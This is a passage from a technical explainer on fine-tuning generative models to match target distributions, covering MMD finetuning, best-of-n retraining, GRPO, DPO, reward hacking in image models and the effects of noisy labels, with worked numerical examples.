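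Renz and colleagues recommend also reporting the probability a generator assigns to molecules held out from training. AddCarbon would do badly on this measure, since it can generate only molecules that differ by one carbon from those in its training set. But a high likelihood wouldn't guarantee good samples either, as the mixture with 99% noise showed.

AddCarbon would still score well against recent generators. *Higher-Order Molecular Grammars for Generative and Foundation Models in Chemistry* (2026) lists nine generators on the same benchmark, scored out of 100. Their best Fréchet score is 84.4 and their best KL score is 97.7, compared with AddCarbon's 87.1 and 98.2. The scales may differ slightly, because real training molecules get a Fréchet score of 96.1 in the 2026 paper and only 92.9 in the older table.

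### Learning from 174 antibiotics

A small set of known drugs gives a generator few examples to learn from, which is a good reason to match chosen features instead of whole molecules. Diamant and Trippe (2026) tried this with 174 antibiotics in *Calibrating Generative Models to Feature Distributions with MMD Finetuning*, starting from a model trained on the 1.3 million drug-like molecules in the GuacaMol dataset.

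A fingerprint of 256 yes-or-no entries describes each molecule by recording the presence of small groups of atoms. The similarity of two molecules is the number of "yes" entries they share, divided by the number of entries that are "yes" in at least one of them. If one molecule has 30 "yes" entries, another has 40, and they share 20, their similarity is 20/50, or 0.4. With this similarity as the kernel, training minimizes the squared MMD between generated molecules and antibiotics, plus a KL penalty. The relax loss is the special case in which the kernel compares only averages.

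Apart from the KL penalty, each generated molecule's reward is proportional to its average similarity to the antibiotics minus its average similarity to the rest of the batch. The energy-based method of Jelassi and colleagues uses a similar reward.

Diamant and Trippe compared this with matching only the average fingerprint and with ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the antibiotics. The table gives the results at the same KL divergence from the base model. Mismatch is the squared MMD from the antibiotics, measured on fingerprints, on scaffolds (the molecule's framework of rings and connecting chains) and on eleven general properties such as weight.

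| Training | Fingerprint mismatch | Scaffold mismatch | General property mismatch | Valid molecules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.036 | 0.24 | 1.1 | 87% |
| Supervised, on whole antibiotics | 0.007 | 0.085 | 0.036 | 67% |
| Average fingerprint | 0.014 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 92% |
| Distribution of fingerprints | 0.005 | 0.039 | 0.15 | 95% |

Matching the distribution of fingerprints improved the group statistics and cut the share of invalid molecules by more than half. Supervised fine-tuning matched fingerprints almost as well and general properties better, but a third of its molecules were invalid. Its low fingerprint mismatch doesn't account for these invalid molecules because Diamant and Trippe calculated it from valid molecules only.

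They attribute the difference to how each method treats invalid molecules. The supervised loss doesn't use the model's own outputs, including invalid ones. The MMD methods give every invalid molecule a fingerprint of all zeros, which has no similarity to any antibiotic. Suppose 13% of the molecules were invalid and the valid ones already matched the antibiotics perfectly. A valid molecule would then be 13% less similar to the batch than to the antibiotics, on average, because the invalid ones contribute zero. It would get a positive reward, an invalid molecule would get none, and training would shift probability toward valid molecules. This advantage shrinks as the share of invalid molecules falls, so the last few are the hardest to remove.

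The fingerprint target implicitly requires all the molecules to be valid, because all the antibiotics are. This is similar to the requirement that every text be about sports.

However, a molecule can be valid even if a chemist couldn't make it or it wouldn't kill bacteria. Diamant and Trippe also report that over 98% of the generated molecules differed from one another, and conclude that the model hadn't memorized the antibiotics. That rules out wholesale copying of 174 molecules, but copies with a few atoms changed can also count as different, as AddCarbon shows.

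The kernel method also improved on the earlier protein result. It targeted the full distribution of helix and strand content and left Genie2 with about half the mismatch with natural proteins that remained after training with the relax loss. The comparison covers this mismatch and the distance from the base model, but not design failures.

A third experiment used enhancers, stretches of DNA that raise the activity of genes. AlphaGenome, a model that predicts activity from sequence, predicted high activity for few of the base model's sequences. After tuning, the predicted activity of the model's sequences was much closer to that of real enhancers for most of the 47 groups of sequences. Since AlphaGenome supplied the features for both training and evaluation, the experiment can't distinguish more active DNA from DNA that exploits AlphaGenome's errors.

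### Prose with human word frequencies

Rosmine (2026), in *Fixing LLM writing with Distribution Fine Tuning*, studied why language models write in a recognizable style. Rosmine first used ordinary supervised fine-tuning to train Qwen3 models on 185,000 cleaned web documents, then compared the models' texts with documents held out from training.

The results depended heavily on temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less probable words. At 1.0 the model samples from its learned distribution, and at lower values it picks the most probable words more often. Rosmine counted texts with three consecutive sentences that begin with the same word, and texts with stray non-English characters.

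| Source of texts | Repeated sentence openings | Non-English characters |
|---|---|---|
| People | 17.4% | 0.1% |
| Supervised, temperature 0.7 | 53.3% | 1% |
| Supervised, temperature 0.8 | 43.8% | 3.2% |
| Supervised, temperature 0.9 | 29.9% | 9.1% |
| Supervised, temperature 1.0 | 16.3% | 36.45% |
| Distribution Fine Tuning | 18.6% | 8.1% |

The supervised model matched human word frequencies most closely at temperature 1.0, where it also repeated openings at a nearly human rate. But more than a third of its texts at that temperature contained non-English characters, and the example Rosmine prints also drifts between unrelated subjects. Lower temperatures removed most of the stray characters but made the prose repetitive.

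Word frequencies can match this well even though many texts contain errors, because the errors are rare per word. If errors are independent, one stray token in about 2,200 would put an error in 36% of 1,000-token texts. Rosmine's distance adds up squared differences in frequency, so it depends mostly on common tokens and barely changes when a few Chinese or Korean characters are scattered through the texts. At temperature 0.8, ten tokens, including "the" and the period, accounted for 87% of the squared distance.

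Rosmine's remedy, Distribution Fine Tuning, adds a training stage meant to bring the distribution of whole outputs closer to that of the training data. For the 14-billion-parameter model, it cut the MMD between generated and human texts from 0.037 to 0.018. It also raised a judge's score from 0.49 to 0.80. This score is twice the share of comparisons in which the judge preferred the model's text to a person's, so the model's win rate rose from about 25% to 40%. The baseline was demanding because it used the best supervised result on each measure across all settings. A second table gives the tuned model's judge score as 0.73.

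The judge is a language model, GPT5.4-mini, and its preferences differ from those of human readers. It chose text from the unmodified GPT 5.4 over human writing in 98% of comparisons. Seven other judges also scored the new method above the supervised baseline, but the margins varied widely, from 0.37 to 0.41 with GPT 5.5 as judge and from 0.35 to 0.65 with Grok 4.3.

Rosmine has not published the algorithm and markets it as a training service, so outsiders can't repeat the training or check whether the gains come from matching a distribution or from some signal about individual texts. The results in the table suggest a better tradeoff than adjusting temperature alone, with fewer stray characters than at a temperature of 0.9 and far fewer repeated openings. But 8.1% of the texts contained stray characters, about 80 times the human rate.

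### Why single outputs improved in some cases

The clearest improvement was in the antibiotics experiment, where a broken output worsened the match to the target. Diamant and Trippe also trained on scaffolds and on general properties, with both the kernel method and average matching. Validity rose from 87% to between 92% and 98% in all six cases, so the improvement didn't depend on comparing full distributions. Every version gave invalid molecules a feature vector of zeros. Giving them the features of a typical antibiotic instead would directly test whether validity rose because invalid molecules worsened the match. If so, the gain should disappear.

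In the protein experiments, a structure that no sequence would fold into counted toward the target as much as a sound one with the same helix and strand content. In the animal experiment, GPT o5-mini labeled some failures "none", but that label had no target. A target of zero for "none" would have penalized the dogs and house cats, but not a blended face labeled as a fox.

The stories also had no protection of this kind, but they showed no obvious damage. A likely explanation is that Gemma could already write about a female lawyer as well as about a male one, while TarFlow had to produce far more of the two animals it drew least often. The size of the required shift doesn't explain the difference, since an exact tilt to equal shares would have meant a KL divergence of about 0.37 nats for the animals and about 0.26 for a profession that started with 18% women. The evidence is also uneven,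 because the FID for the animals used 50,000 pictures and the stories were judged from a handful of examples.

Whether a method seems to help or harm single outputs also depends on what it is compared with. Genie2's failures were more common after calibration than in the base model, but far less common than with extra noise. Distribution Fine Tuning produced fewer stray characters than supervised training did at temperature 1.0, but more than it did at 0.8.

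Counting broken outputs against the target works only for defects that the chosen measurements can detect. AddCarbon's molecules were all valid and all counted as new, so adding targets for validity and novelty would have corrected nothing.

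## What feedback on each output adds, and how it fails

A group's mean score contains very little information about any one of its members. Suppose a judge scores n independent outputs whose scores have the same standard deviation σ. The mean has a standard deviation of σ/√n. Its covariance with any one score is σ²/n, because each output contributes 1/n of the mean. The correlation between the mean and one output's score is therefore

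(σ²/n) / (σ · σ/√n) = 1/√n.

The correlation between one output's score and the mean is 0.1 for 100 outputs and about 0.0045 for 50,000. Squaring it gives the share of the variation in one output's score that the mean explains, which is 1% for 100 outputs and 0.002% for 50,000.

Counts are just as vague. "Fifty of these hundred pictures are good" is consistent with about 10²⁹ different ways of labeling the pictures. If each picture has an even chance of being good, the hundred labels contain 100 bits of information, and the count gives about 4.4 of those bits on average.

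In distribution matching, software can usually measure the target property on every output, so what training lacks is information about quality.

### Learning about individuals from groups

A trainer can learn much more from group labels when the groups have different known shares of good examples. Lu, Niu and colleagues (2018) prove in *On the Minimal Supervision for Training Any Binary Classifier* that two such groups are enough to train a classifier of individuals. They assume that the groups differ only in their mix of good and bad examples, with the good examples in both groups coming from one distribution and the bad examples from another. The trainer must know the share of good examples in each group and in the population where the classifier will be used.

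Suppose 90% of the pictures in one group are good and 40% in another. If any measurement averages A over the first group and B over the second, solving two equations gives its average for good pictures, 1.2A − 0.2B, and for flawed pictures, 1.8B − 0.8A. For example, a classifier that accepts 73% of the first group and 38% of the second must accept 80% of the good pictures and 10% of the flawed ones. The trainer can therefore calculate and reduce the classifier's error rates without labeling any single picture.

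Lu and colleagues also prove that one group isn't enough to make this correction for an arbitrary classifier. Two groups with similar shares of good pictures are little better in practice. If the shares are 51% and 50%, the formula for good pictures becomes 50A − 49B, which magnifies sampling errors about fiftyfold.

With many groups, a classifier can instead learn by predicting each group's share of good pictures. *On Learning from Label Proportions* (2014) justifies this approach under mild conditions. This requires more data. If the trainer forms groups at random, their shares differ only by chance, and these differences shrink as the groups grow. In groups of 100 with half the pictures good on average, the standard deviation of the share is only 5 percentage points.

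Busa-Fekete, Dick and colleagues (2025) show in *Nearly Optimal Sample Complexity for Learning with Label Proportions* that learning from the label proportions of random groups of k examples takes about k times as many examples as learning from individual labels, for squared error and ignoring logarithmic factors. No method can generally do better when the candidate models include the best possible predictor. The number of groups needed is therefore about the same as the number of individual labels needed, so the share for a group of 100 pictures is about as informative as a label on one picture. The problem matters in advertising, where Apple and Google report purchases only in aggregate to protect privacy, but advertisers want to predict individual purchases.

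*Rethinking Learning from Label Proportions via Moment Matching* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. The method compares pairs of pictures as well as the average predicted share. If two of the four pictures in a group are foxes, a classifier that gives every picture a fox probability of 0.5 gets the average right. But two pictures drawn at random from the group have a 1/6 chance of both being foxes, while the predictions imply 1/4. Matching pairs therefore penalizes ambiguous predictions that matching the average would accept. The difference shrinks in larger groups. When 50 of 100 pictures are foxes, the chance is 0.2475 and the predictions imply 0.25.

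The table shows accuracy on single test pictures. The last column uses groups of similar pictures instead of random ones.

| Pictures per group | Average share only, random groups | With pairs and larger sets, random groups | With pairs and larger sets, similar pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 93.5% | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| 32 | 90.1% | 92.0% | 92.3% |
| 64 | 75.2% | 84.1% | 89.1% |
| 128 | 60.0% | 66.7% | 75.2% |

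Grouping similar pictures probably helps because it makes the shares differ more between groups. All the figures are somewhat inflated because they are based on each run's best test accuracy.

To use this approach for a generator, a developer could ask people to estimate the share of good pictures in many different batches, train a classifier on those estimates, and use it to score each picture the generator makes. The generator would then receive feedback on each output, even though no person had judged the pictures individually.

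### Keeping the best outputs and retraining

The simplest way to use individual scores is to generate several outputs for each prompt, score them with a judge or reward model, and continue ordinary supervised training on the best ones, which requires no new loss function. If a model ruins 40% of its pictures, as in the second invented set, and the developer keeps the best of every four, a ruined picture is kept only when all four are ruined, which happens 2.6% of the time. A model that matched the distribution of the kept pictures exactly would therefore ruin 2.6% of its own.

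Keeping the highest-scoring of n outputs multiplies an output's probability by n·Fⁿ⁻¹, where F is the share of the base model's outputs that score lower, assuming scores never tie. With n = 4, the factor is 4 for the best outputs, 0.5 for a median one and 0.004 for one at the 10th percentile. The KL divergence from the base model is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 0.64 nats for n = 4 and 3.6 for n = 100.

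Anil, Haque and colleagues (2026) show in *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* that this kind of selection solves a reward-training problem with a KL penalty, where the reward depends on an output's rank. This is useful for diffusion models because it avoids computing the KL divergence.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2 to follow prompts more closely. The reward was VQAScore, an automatic measure of how well a picture fits its prompt. Keeping the best of every four pictures raised the average score on new prompts from 69.2 to 75.9 out of 100. Since VQAScore was both the reward and the test, the gain doesn't show how much improvement people would notice.

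In a test on page layouts, selection with a reward for aligned elements reduced the average misalignment from 0.094 to 0.064. It did so by moving the model away from the reference distribution, and FID against real layouts rose from 8.32 to 10.68.

Selection can also improve the model very little. In an experiment on small molecules, the share of chemically stable ones rose only from 90.5% to 90.8%. A variant that retrained just the early, noisiest steps of generation reached 92.6% with a ninth as many samples. It gave each half-finished molecule the score of the finished one. Anil and colleagues explain that this makes the scores less informative but gives the network a simpler distribution to learn.

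### Lowering the probability of poor outputs

Retraining on the best outputs ignores the rejected ones, which become rarer only because others become more probable. Policy-gradient methods also lower the probability of poor outputs directly. One widely adopted version is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Like the method that Passaro and colleagues describe, it subtracts the mean reward of a group of outputs for one prompt, but it also divides by the standard deviation. Output i receives the advantage

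Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

To follow one update, suppose the model has a single weight z and draws a good picture with probability 1/(1 + exp(−z)). At z = 0.405 this is 60%. A batch contains six good pictures that score 10 and four ruined ones that score 0. The mean is 6 and the standard deviation is 4.90, so each good picture has an advantage of 0.816 and each ruined one −1.225. Increasing z raises the log probability of a good picture at a rate of 0.4 and lowers that of a ruined one at a rate of 0.6. The average of advantage times rate is

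0.6 × 0.816 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 1.225 × 0.6 = 0.20 + 0.29 = 0.49.

With a learning rate of 0.5, z rises by 0.245, to 0.650, and the share of ruined pictures falls from 40% to 34.3%. More than half of the update comes from the ruined pictures.

If the trainer had only the mean score of each batch of ten pictures, it could give all ten the same reward. Chance differences between batches would still move the model in the right direction on average, but an equally reliable update would need about ten times as many pictures.

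The other invented set, ten pictures that all score 6, provides no signal because no picture is above or below the mean. A relative score can't improve uniformly mediocre outputs until the model produces a better one. Dividing by the standard deviation can also inflate trivial differences. If half the pictures score 6.00 and half score 6.01, their advantages are −1 and +1, the same as if the scores had been 0 and 10. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) keeps the formula but replaces the scores with rewards from pairwise preferences.

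*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) compared several types of methods on simplified problems and language models. Methods that generated new answers during training, or explicitly lowered the probability of poor ones, generally did better than methods that only imitated good answers from a fixed dataset. These features mattered most when the base model rarely produced good answers, and imitation worked well when good answers were already common.

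Policy gradients need the probability of each generation step, but Stable Diffusion 3.5 normally turns its starting noise into a picture by a fixed calculation, which doesn't provide one. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) added randomness to each step in a way that, in theory, leaves the overall distribution of pictures unchanged. Each step then has a bell-shaped distribution whose probabilities are easy to compute. Rewarding pictures for showing the right objects in the right numbers, colors and positions raised accuracy from 63% to 95%. In a separate run, rewarding correctly written text raised accuracy from 59% to 92%.

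### The optimum is an exponential tilt

Reward training with a KL penalty looks for the model p that maximizes

E[r(x)] − β·KL(p ‖ b),

where b is the base model and β sets the strength of the penalty. To find the optimum, define

p\*(x) = b(x)·exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

with Z chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(x) = β·log(p\*(x)/b(x)) + β·log Z. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

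β·log Z − β·KL(p ‖ p\*).

The first term doesn't depend on p, and the second is never positive. The maximum is therefore at p = p\*.

This is the same exponential tilt that solves the aggregate-target problem, with r in place of h and 1/β in place of α. Feedback on each output improves quality because the reward measures quality, not because it uses a different kind of optimization.

Tilting the lion-and-fox model to equal shares of the two animals lowered the share of good pictures from 76% to 60%, at a KL divergence of 0.51 nats. Suppose we instead tilt the original model with a reward of 1 for a good picture and 0 for a flawed one, with β = 0.5. This multiplies the odds of a good picture by e², or about 7.4, and raises the share of good pictures from 76% to 96%. The KL divergence is only 0.15 nats, so quality improves with a smaller change to the model.

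The same tilt lowers the share of foxes from 10% to 6% because the model drew foxes worse than lions, even though the reward does not score which animal a picture shows.

### Learning directly from comparisons

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used the formula for the optimum to train on pairwise comparisons without a separate reward model. They start from a standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, under which the probability that people prefer output w to output l is

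σ(r(w) − r(l)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)).

Rearranging the optimum expresses the reward as β·log(p(x)/b(x)) plus a constant that is the same for all outputs to one prompt. The constant cancels in the difference, which leaves the loss

−log σ( β·log(p(w)/b(w)) − β·log(p(l)/b(l)) ).

Before training, p equals b, so the expression inside σ is zero and the loss is ln 2, or 0.693. With β = 0.1, doubling the probability of the preferred answer and halving that of the rejected one lowers the loss to 0.626. Training weights each pair in proportion to σ(r(l) − r(w)), calculated from the model's current probabilities. In this example σ(r(l) − r(w)) falls from 0.5 to 0.465, so training concentrates on pairs that the model still ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that leaving out this weighting could make the model's text degenerate.

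In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, the method did at least as well as reinforcement learning with a reward model at controlling sentiment, summarizing and responding in dialogue. It was also much simpler to run because the model doesn't generate new answers during training.

However, the loss depends only on how much the preferred answer's probability has changed relative to the rejected answer's. It would also be 0.626 if the preferred answer had become half as probable and the rejected one an eighth as probable. A falling loss therefore doesn't show that the preferred answers are becoming more probable.

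Wallace and colleagues (2024) adapted the method to diffusion models by replacing the probability of an output with the error a model makes when predicting the noise in a picture. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Generative Models via Rich Preference Optimization*, give the loss, which in simplified notation is

−log σ( c·[ (e_b(w) − e_p(w)) − (e_b(l) − e_p(l)) ] ).

Here e_b and e_p are the squared errors of the frozen base model and the model in training, and c combines β with a weight for the noise level. Each step adds noise to both pictures, and both models predict that noise. The loss falls when the predictions of the model in training improve more for the preferred picture than for the rejected one.

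### Feedback that locates the error

A yes-or-no verdict on a picture provides at most one bit of information. Marking which of 64 squares contains the flaw can provide up to six more bits. In 2024, Liang and colleagues collected this kind of detailed feedback on 18,000 generated pictures. According to Zhao and colleagues, the dataset contains scores for several aspects of each picture, marks on the regions that don't fit the prompt, and text descriptions of the mismatch.

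Zhao and colleagues built preference data from written critiques. One AI model critiques a picture, and another turns the critique into short editing instructions, such as changing a red dog to yellow. An image editor then applies them, leaving most of the picture unchanged. They use a reward model to choose whether the original or the edited picture is labeled as preferred. In a check with the reward model ImageReward, about 60% of the edits raised the score. Because the two pictures are otherwise similar, comparing them isolates the correction better than comparing unrelated pictures would.

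The table shows the results for Stable Diffusion 1.5, fine-tuned with the diffusion version of direct preference optimization. PickScore, like ImageReward, predicts human preferences.

| Training pairs | ImageReward | PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.173 | 20.33 |
| 100,000 with human labels | 0.278 | 20.66 |
| 200,000 with human labels | 0.364 | 20.74 |
| 100,000 with human labels and 100,000 from critiques | 0.440 | 20.75 |
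| 100,000 relabeled by ImageReward | 0.391 | 20.45 |
| 100,000 relabeled by ImageReward and 100,000 from critiques | 0.525 | 20.54 |

Pairs from critiques worked at least as well as the same number of additional human-labeled pairs, but their PickScores were nearly the same. The gain in ImageReward is harder to interpret, because relabeling 100,000 ordinary pairs with ImageReward raised that score by a larger amount than doubling the human data did. Some of the gain may therefore come from using reward models as judges. A comparison with 200,000 relabeled pairs and no critiques would help settle this. No people rated the resulting pictures.

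Whether a critique helped also depended on which model wrote it. GPT-4o gave worse editing instructions after writing its own critique than when it was given only the picture and prompt. Its instructions improved when it received a critique from LLaVA-Critic, a model built to evaluate pictures.

More detailed feedback doesn't always produce a better reward model. Collins, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down*, used about 5,000 generated pictures, each rated by nine people. They trained one reward model directly on the average ratings. Another first predicted up to twelve attributes, such as distortion, brightness and whether the objects matched the prompt, then combined them into an overall score. The first, simpler model predicted people's ratings of other pictures more accurately.

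Collins and colleagues also used both reward models to select from newly generated pictures and asked people to compare the selections. People preferred the simpler model's choice in 25.6% of cases and the detailed model's choice in 24.9%, and were unsure in the remaining 49.5%.

To find out why detailed feedback hadn't helped, the researchers replaced human ratings with a fixed rule, under which a picture was good or bad depending on whether it was photorealistic, visually compelling and chaotic. A model trained on these three attributes now outperformed one trained only on the final verdicts. Training on other attributes instead sharply reduced accuracy. Detailed feedback therefore helped only when it covered the attributes that determined the verdict, and a developer often doesn't know those in advance.

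An AI model supplied the attribute scores, and its mistakes could partly explain the weak result with human ratings. The study tested separate scores for whole pictures, so it doesn't show whether marking the exact location of a flaw would help.

### Scores that rise while the pictures get worse

Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Feedback Efficient Online Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*, point out that scoring a single protein or molecule can take a laboratory experiment. Automatic scores are easier to obtain, but they make reward hacking possible.

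Liu and colleagues measured the problem by training with and without a KL penalty. The task score in the table is the score used as the reward in each run. They also computed ImageReward and DeQA, an automatic measure of picture quality, on a separate set of prompts.

| Reward | KL penalty | Task score before | Task score after | DeQA | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | | | | 4.07 | 0.87 |
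| Correct objects | No | 0.63 | 0.95 | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| Correct objects | Yes | 0.63 | 0.95 | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| Correct text | No | 0.59 | 0.93 | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| Correct text | Yes | 0.59 | 0.92 | 4.06 | 0.95 |
| PickScore | No | 21.72 | 23.41 | 4.16 | 1.24 |
| PickScore | Yes | 21.72 | 23.31 | 4.22 | 1.28 |

With the reward for correct objects, both models reached 0.95, but quality fell from 4.07 to 2.77 without the penalty and stayed almost unchanged, at 4.01, with it. An object detector can count four giraffes in an ugly picture as well as in an attractive one, so a reward based only on the detector's result does nothing to preserve other aspects of the picture.

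The penalty slowed training, and Liu and colleagues still saw occasional reward hacking on certain prompts. Even a perfectly trained model can exploit a flawed reward, because a KL penalty limits the effect of an error in the reward but doesn't correct it. Suppose 1% of the base model's pictures have a glitch that raises their reward by 3, and all other pictures earn the same reward. With β = 0.5, the tilt multiplies the odds of a glitch by e⁶, or about 400, so 80% of the tuned model's pictures have it. With β = 2, only 4% do, but the model also shifts less toward pictures that are actually better.

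### Good pictures that all look alike

When Liu and colleagues used PickScore as the reward without a KL penalty, all five automatic measures of picture quality and preference that they computed on the separate prompts were higher than for the base model. But the pictures converged on a single style, and different starting noise produced nearly identical results for the same prompt. The KL penalty prevented this with almost no loss in PickScore. They supported the claim of lost variety with example pictures but no numerical measure of diversity.

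Rewards for single outputs don't measure variety, so training on them with a weak KL penalty can remove most of it. Suppose a model draws two styles equally often, and the reward model scores one of them 0.2 higher on average. If scores don't vary within each style, the optimal model under a KL penalty with weight β = 0.05 favors the higher-scoring style by odds of e⁴, or about 55 to 1, and uses it in 98% of pictures. *DiverseGRPO* (2025) finds that most work on reinforcement learning for image models focuses on efficiency and overlooks this kind of collapse.

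Some faults appear only across many outputs. If a language model names the hero Clara in 30% of its stories, a person has to read several of them to notice. Scoring stories one at a time can't distinguish this model from one that writes equally good stories with varied names, because both get the same average score. Judging each story more strictly or accurately wouldn't help.

A developer who notices the repetition could penalize the name Clara. But if Marcus was the hero of another 20% of the stories, a tilt that eliminates Clara raises his share to 29%. The reward for each story can penalize whichever name is currently too common only if it depends on the model's other stories. Diamant and Trippe's kernel method has this kind of reward, which subtracts a molecule's similarity to the rest of the batch. Anil and colleagues used a simpler rule in their molecule experiment, keeping only one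 copy of each molecule before retraining.

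## How wrong labels affect both kinds of training

Suppose a judge scores pictures from 0 to 10, with random errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of 3 points. A single score is then a poor measure of a picture's quality, but the mean of 10,000 scores is off by only about 0.03 points, because independent errors largely cancel. Another judge scores every picture exactly 1 point too high. This judge ranks the pictures perfectly, but the mean score is also 1 point too high, and averaging more scores doesn't reduce the error.

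If each score is the true quality plus a bias b and independent noise with standard deviation τ, the mean of n scores differs from the true mean by b plus a random error with standard deviation τ/√n. A constant bias makes a target for the mean wrong but doesn't affect training that subtracts the group's mean from each score. Random noise largely averages out of the mean when n is large, but it still harms training on the individual scores because it changes how they compare with each other. But real biases are seldom constant. A judge who overrates bright pictures, for example, distorts the ranking as well as the mean.

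Random errors don't always cancel out across a group. Noise with variance τ² adds τ² to the variance of the scores, so a model tuned to make its noisy scores match a histogram of exact scores would have to make its outputs too uniform to compensate. Random mistakes in yes-or-no labels also usually change the number of yeses.

### A target met only on paper

Suppose a developer wants half of a model's faces to be women's, and counts them with a classifier that recognizes 90% of women (its sensitivity) and 80% of men (its specificity). If the true share of women is p, the classifier reports

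r = 0.9p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.7p.

A report of 50% means that p is 0.3/0.7, or about 43%. The two kinds of mistake cancel only when two-thirds of the faces are women's. For sensitivity s and specificity c, the correction is

p = (r + c − 1) / (s + c − 1).

To get 50% women, the developer should aim for a reported share of 55%.

The formula fails if s + c equals 1, because the verdicts are then unrelated to gender. When s + c is close to 1, the formula greatly magnifies sampling error, though here the factor is only 1/0.7, or about 1.4. The developer must also know s and c for the pictures being counted, which may differ from the photographs used to test the classifier.

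In *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023) measured how much classifier errors distort estimates of what a generator produces. They paid people to label about 9,000 pictures from each of two face generators and used about 2,000 labeled pictures from Stable Diffusion. A classifier with about 97% accuracy misjudged one generator's share of women by 4.98% of its true value. A correction based on the classifier's error rates reduced this to 0.62%. For one Stable Diffusion prompt, the correction reduced the error from 9.14% to 0.05%.

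Some earlier papers had reported improvements in balance of 0.32% to 2.35%, less than the smallest uncorrected error for the face generators. These improvements may still be real, because two generators measured with the same error rates keep their order by share of women. But their order by distance from 50% can change. With the 90/80 classifier, a balanced generator appears to draw 55% women, and one that draws 43% women appears balanced.

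Fine-tuning can make the problem much worse, because it can change the classifier's error rates. Suppose only 10% of the base model's faces are women's. The classifier reports 27%, and just a third of the faces it counts as women's really are. If the verdict serves as h(x) in the method of Smith and colleagues, an exact exponential tilt treats all these faces alike and leaves that proportion at a third. When the reported share reaches 50%, the true share is only about 17%:

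0.5 × (0.09/0.27) + 0.5 × (0.01/0.73) ≈ 0.17.

The classifier's sensitivity on the tuned model's faces has risen to 96%, and its specificity has fallen to 60%. If the developer used the old error rates, the correction formula would still give 43%. Even a reported share of 100% would mean only 33% women. A real network might respond to the reward by drawing more women in general, which would bring the share closer to 43%. The only way to find out the actual share is to have people label a sample of the tuned model's pictures.

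Rare classes are the most vulnerable to wrong labels. Foxes made up 2.6% of the animal pictures before tuning, according to the language model that labeled them. If it had mistaken 1% of the other animals for foxes, more than a third of the pictures labeled as foxes would have shown something else, and an exact tilt would have increased their share along with that of the real foxes.

### Errors that a model copies from its data

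Now suppose the labels are in the training data, and 20% of the pictures with the label "cat" show dogs. Splitting these pictures by what they really show gives

p(x | label "cat") = 0.8·p(x | cat, label "cat") + 0.2·p(x | dog, label "cat").

If mislabeling depends only on the animal and not on the particular picture, the mislabeled dogs look like any other dogs, and this becomes

p(x | label "cat") = 0.8·p(x | cat) + 0.2·p(x | dog).

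With more classes, the right side of the equation has one term for each true class y, weighted by the probability of y given the label. If 20% of the images labelled "cat" show dogs, a model that matches the data perfectly draws a dog for 20% of "cat" requests.

Comparing the model with the same data can't reveal this, because the KL divergence, the Fréchet distance and the MMD between the model's "cats" and the data's "cats" are all zero. A model that drew only cats would score worse on all three, just as the model that wrote only excellent essays did. More data wouldn't help, since the share of wrong labels would stay the same.

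A classifier trained on the same labels can do much better than a generator. "Cat" is still the most common label for clear pictures of cats, so a classifier that picks the most common label names the animal correctly every time. A generator samples from the whole mixture of correctly and incorrectly labeled examples, so it reproduces the errors at their full rate.

In *Robustness of Conditional GANs to Noisy Labels*, Thekumparampil, Khetan and colleagues (2018) replaced a share of the training labels with random wrong ones. With 20% wrong labels, a GAN trained on handwritten digits drew the requested digit 76.5% of the time, close to the 80% expected if it only copied the label errors. On CIFAR-10, a GAN produced the requested class 50.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% after training on correct labels. Copying the errors alone would have left it at about 60%, so the wrong labels probably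 made training harder too.

These mismatches can have almost no effect on the overall FID, just as when DeVries and colleagues paired shapes with the wrong boxes. In *Label-Noise Robust Diffusion Models*, Na, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained diffusion models on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels wrong. The table shows the FID for all pictures together and the average of the FIDs for each class. The last column shows how accurately a classifier labeled real pictures after training only on the model's pictures, labeled with the requested classes.

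| Labels and training method | Overall FID | Class-wise FID | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, ordinary training | 1.92 | 10.23 | 77.7% |
| 40% wrong, ordinary training | 2.07 | 30.45 | 47.2% |
| 40% wrong, corrected training | 2.43 | 15.92 | 62.3% |

With ordinary training, the wrong labels barely changed the overall FID but tripled the class-wise FID. The correction roughly halved the class-wise FID but worsened the overall FID, so a developer who checked only the overall FID would have rejected it.

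### Generators that allow for wrong labels

Thekumparampil and colleagues corrected their GAN for wrong labels by adding the same noise to the labels of generated pictures. After the generator draws a picture for the request "cat", the method randomly changes the label at the training data's error rate, then passes the pair to the discriminator. With two equally common classes and 20% of labels flipped, a generator that always draws the right animal ends up with 20% mismatched pairs, the same as the data. A generator that copied the errors would end up with 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, or 32%, and the discriminator could detect the difference.

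The correction raised accuracy from 76.5% to 99.4% on digits and from 50.7% to 72.4% on CIFAR-10. Even with 70% wrong labels, it reached 97.8% on digits, because the correct label was still more common than any single wrong one. But noisier labels are harder to learn from. In the two-class case, the total variation distance from the true distribution is up to 1/(1 − 2ε) times the distance measured with noisy labels, where ε is the flip rate. That factor is 1.7 when 20% of labels are flipped and 5 when 40% are.

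The basic version needs the error rates, but another version learned them during training and did about as well up to moderate noise. Kaneko, Ushiku and Harada (2018), in *Label-Noise Robust Generative Adversarial Networks*, also built a model of the noise into GAN training.

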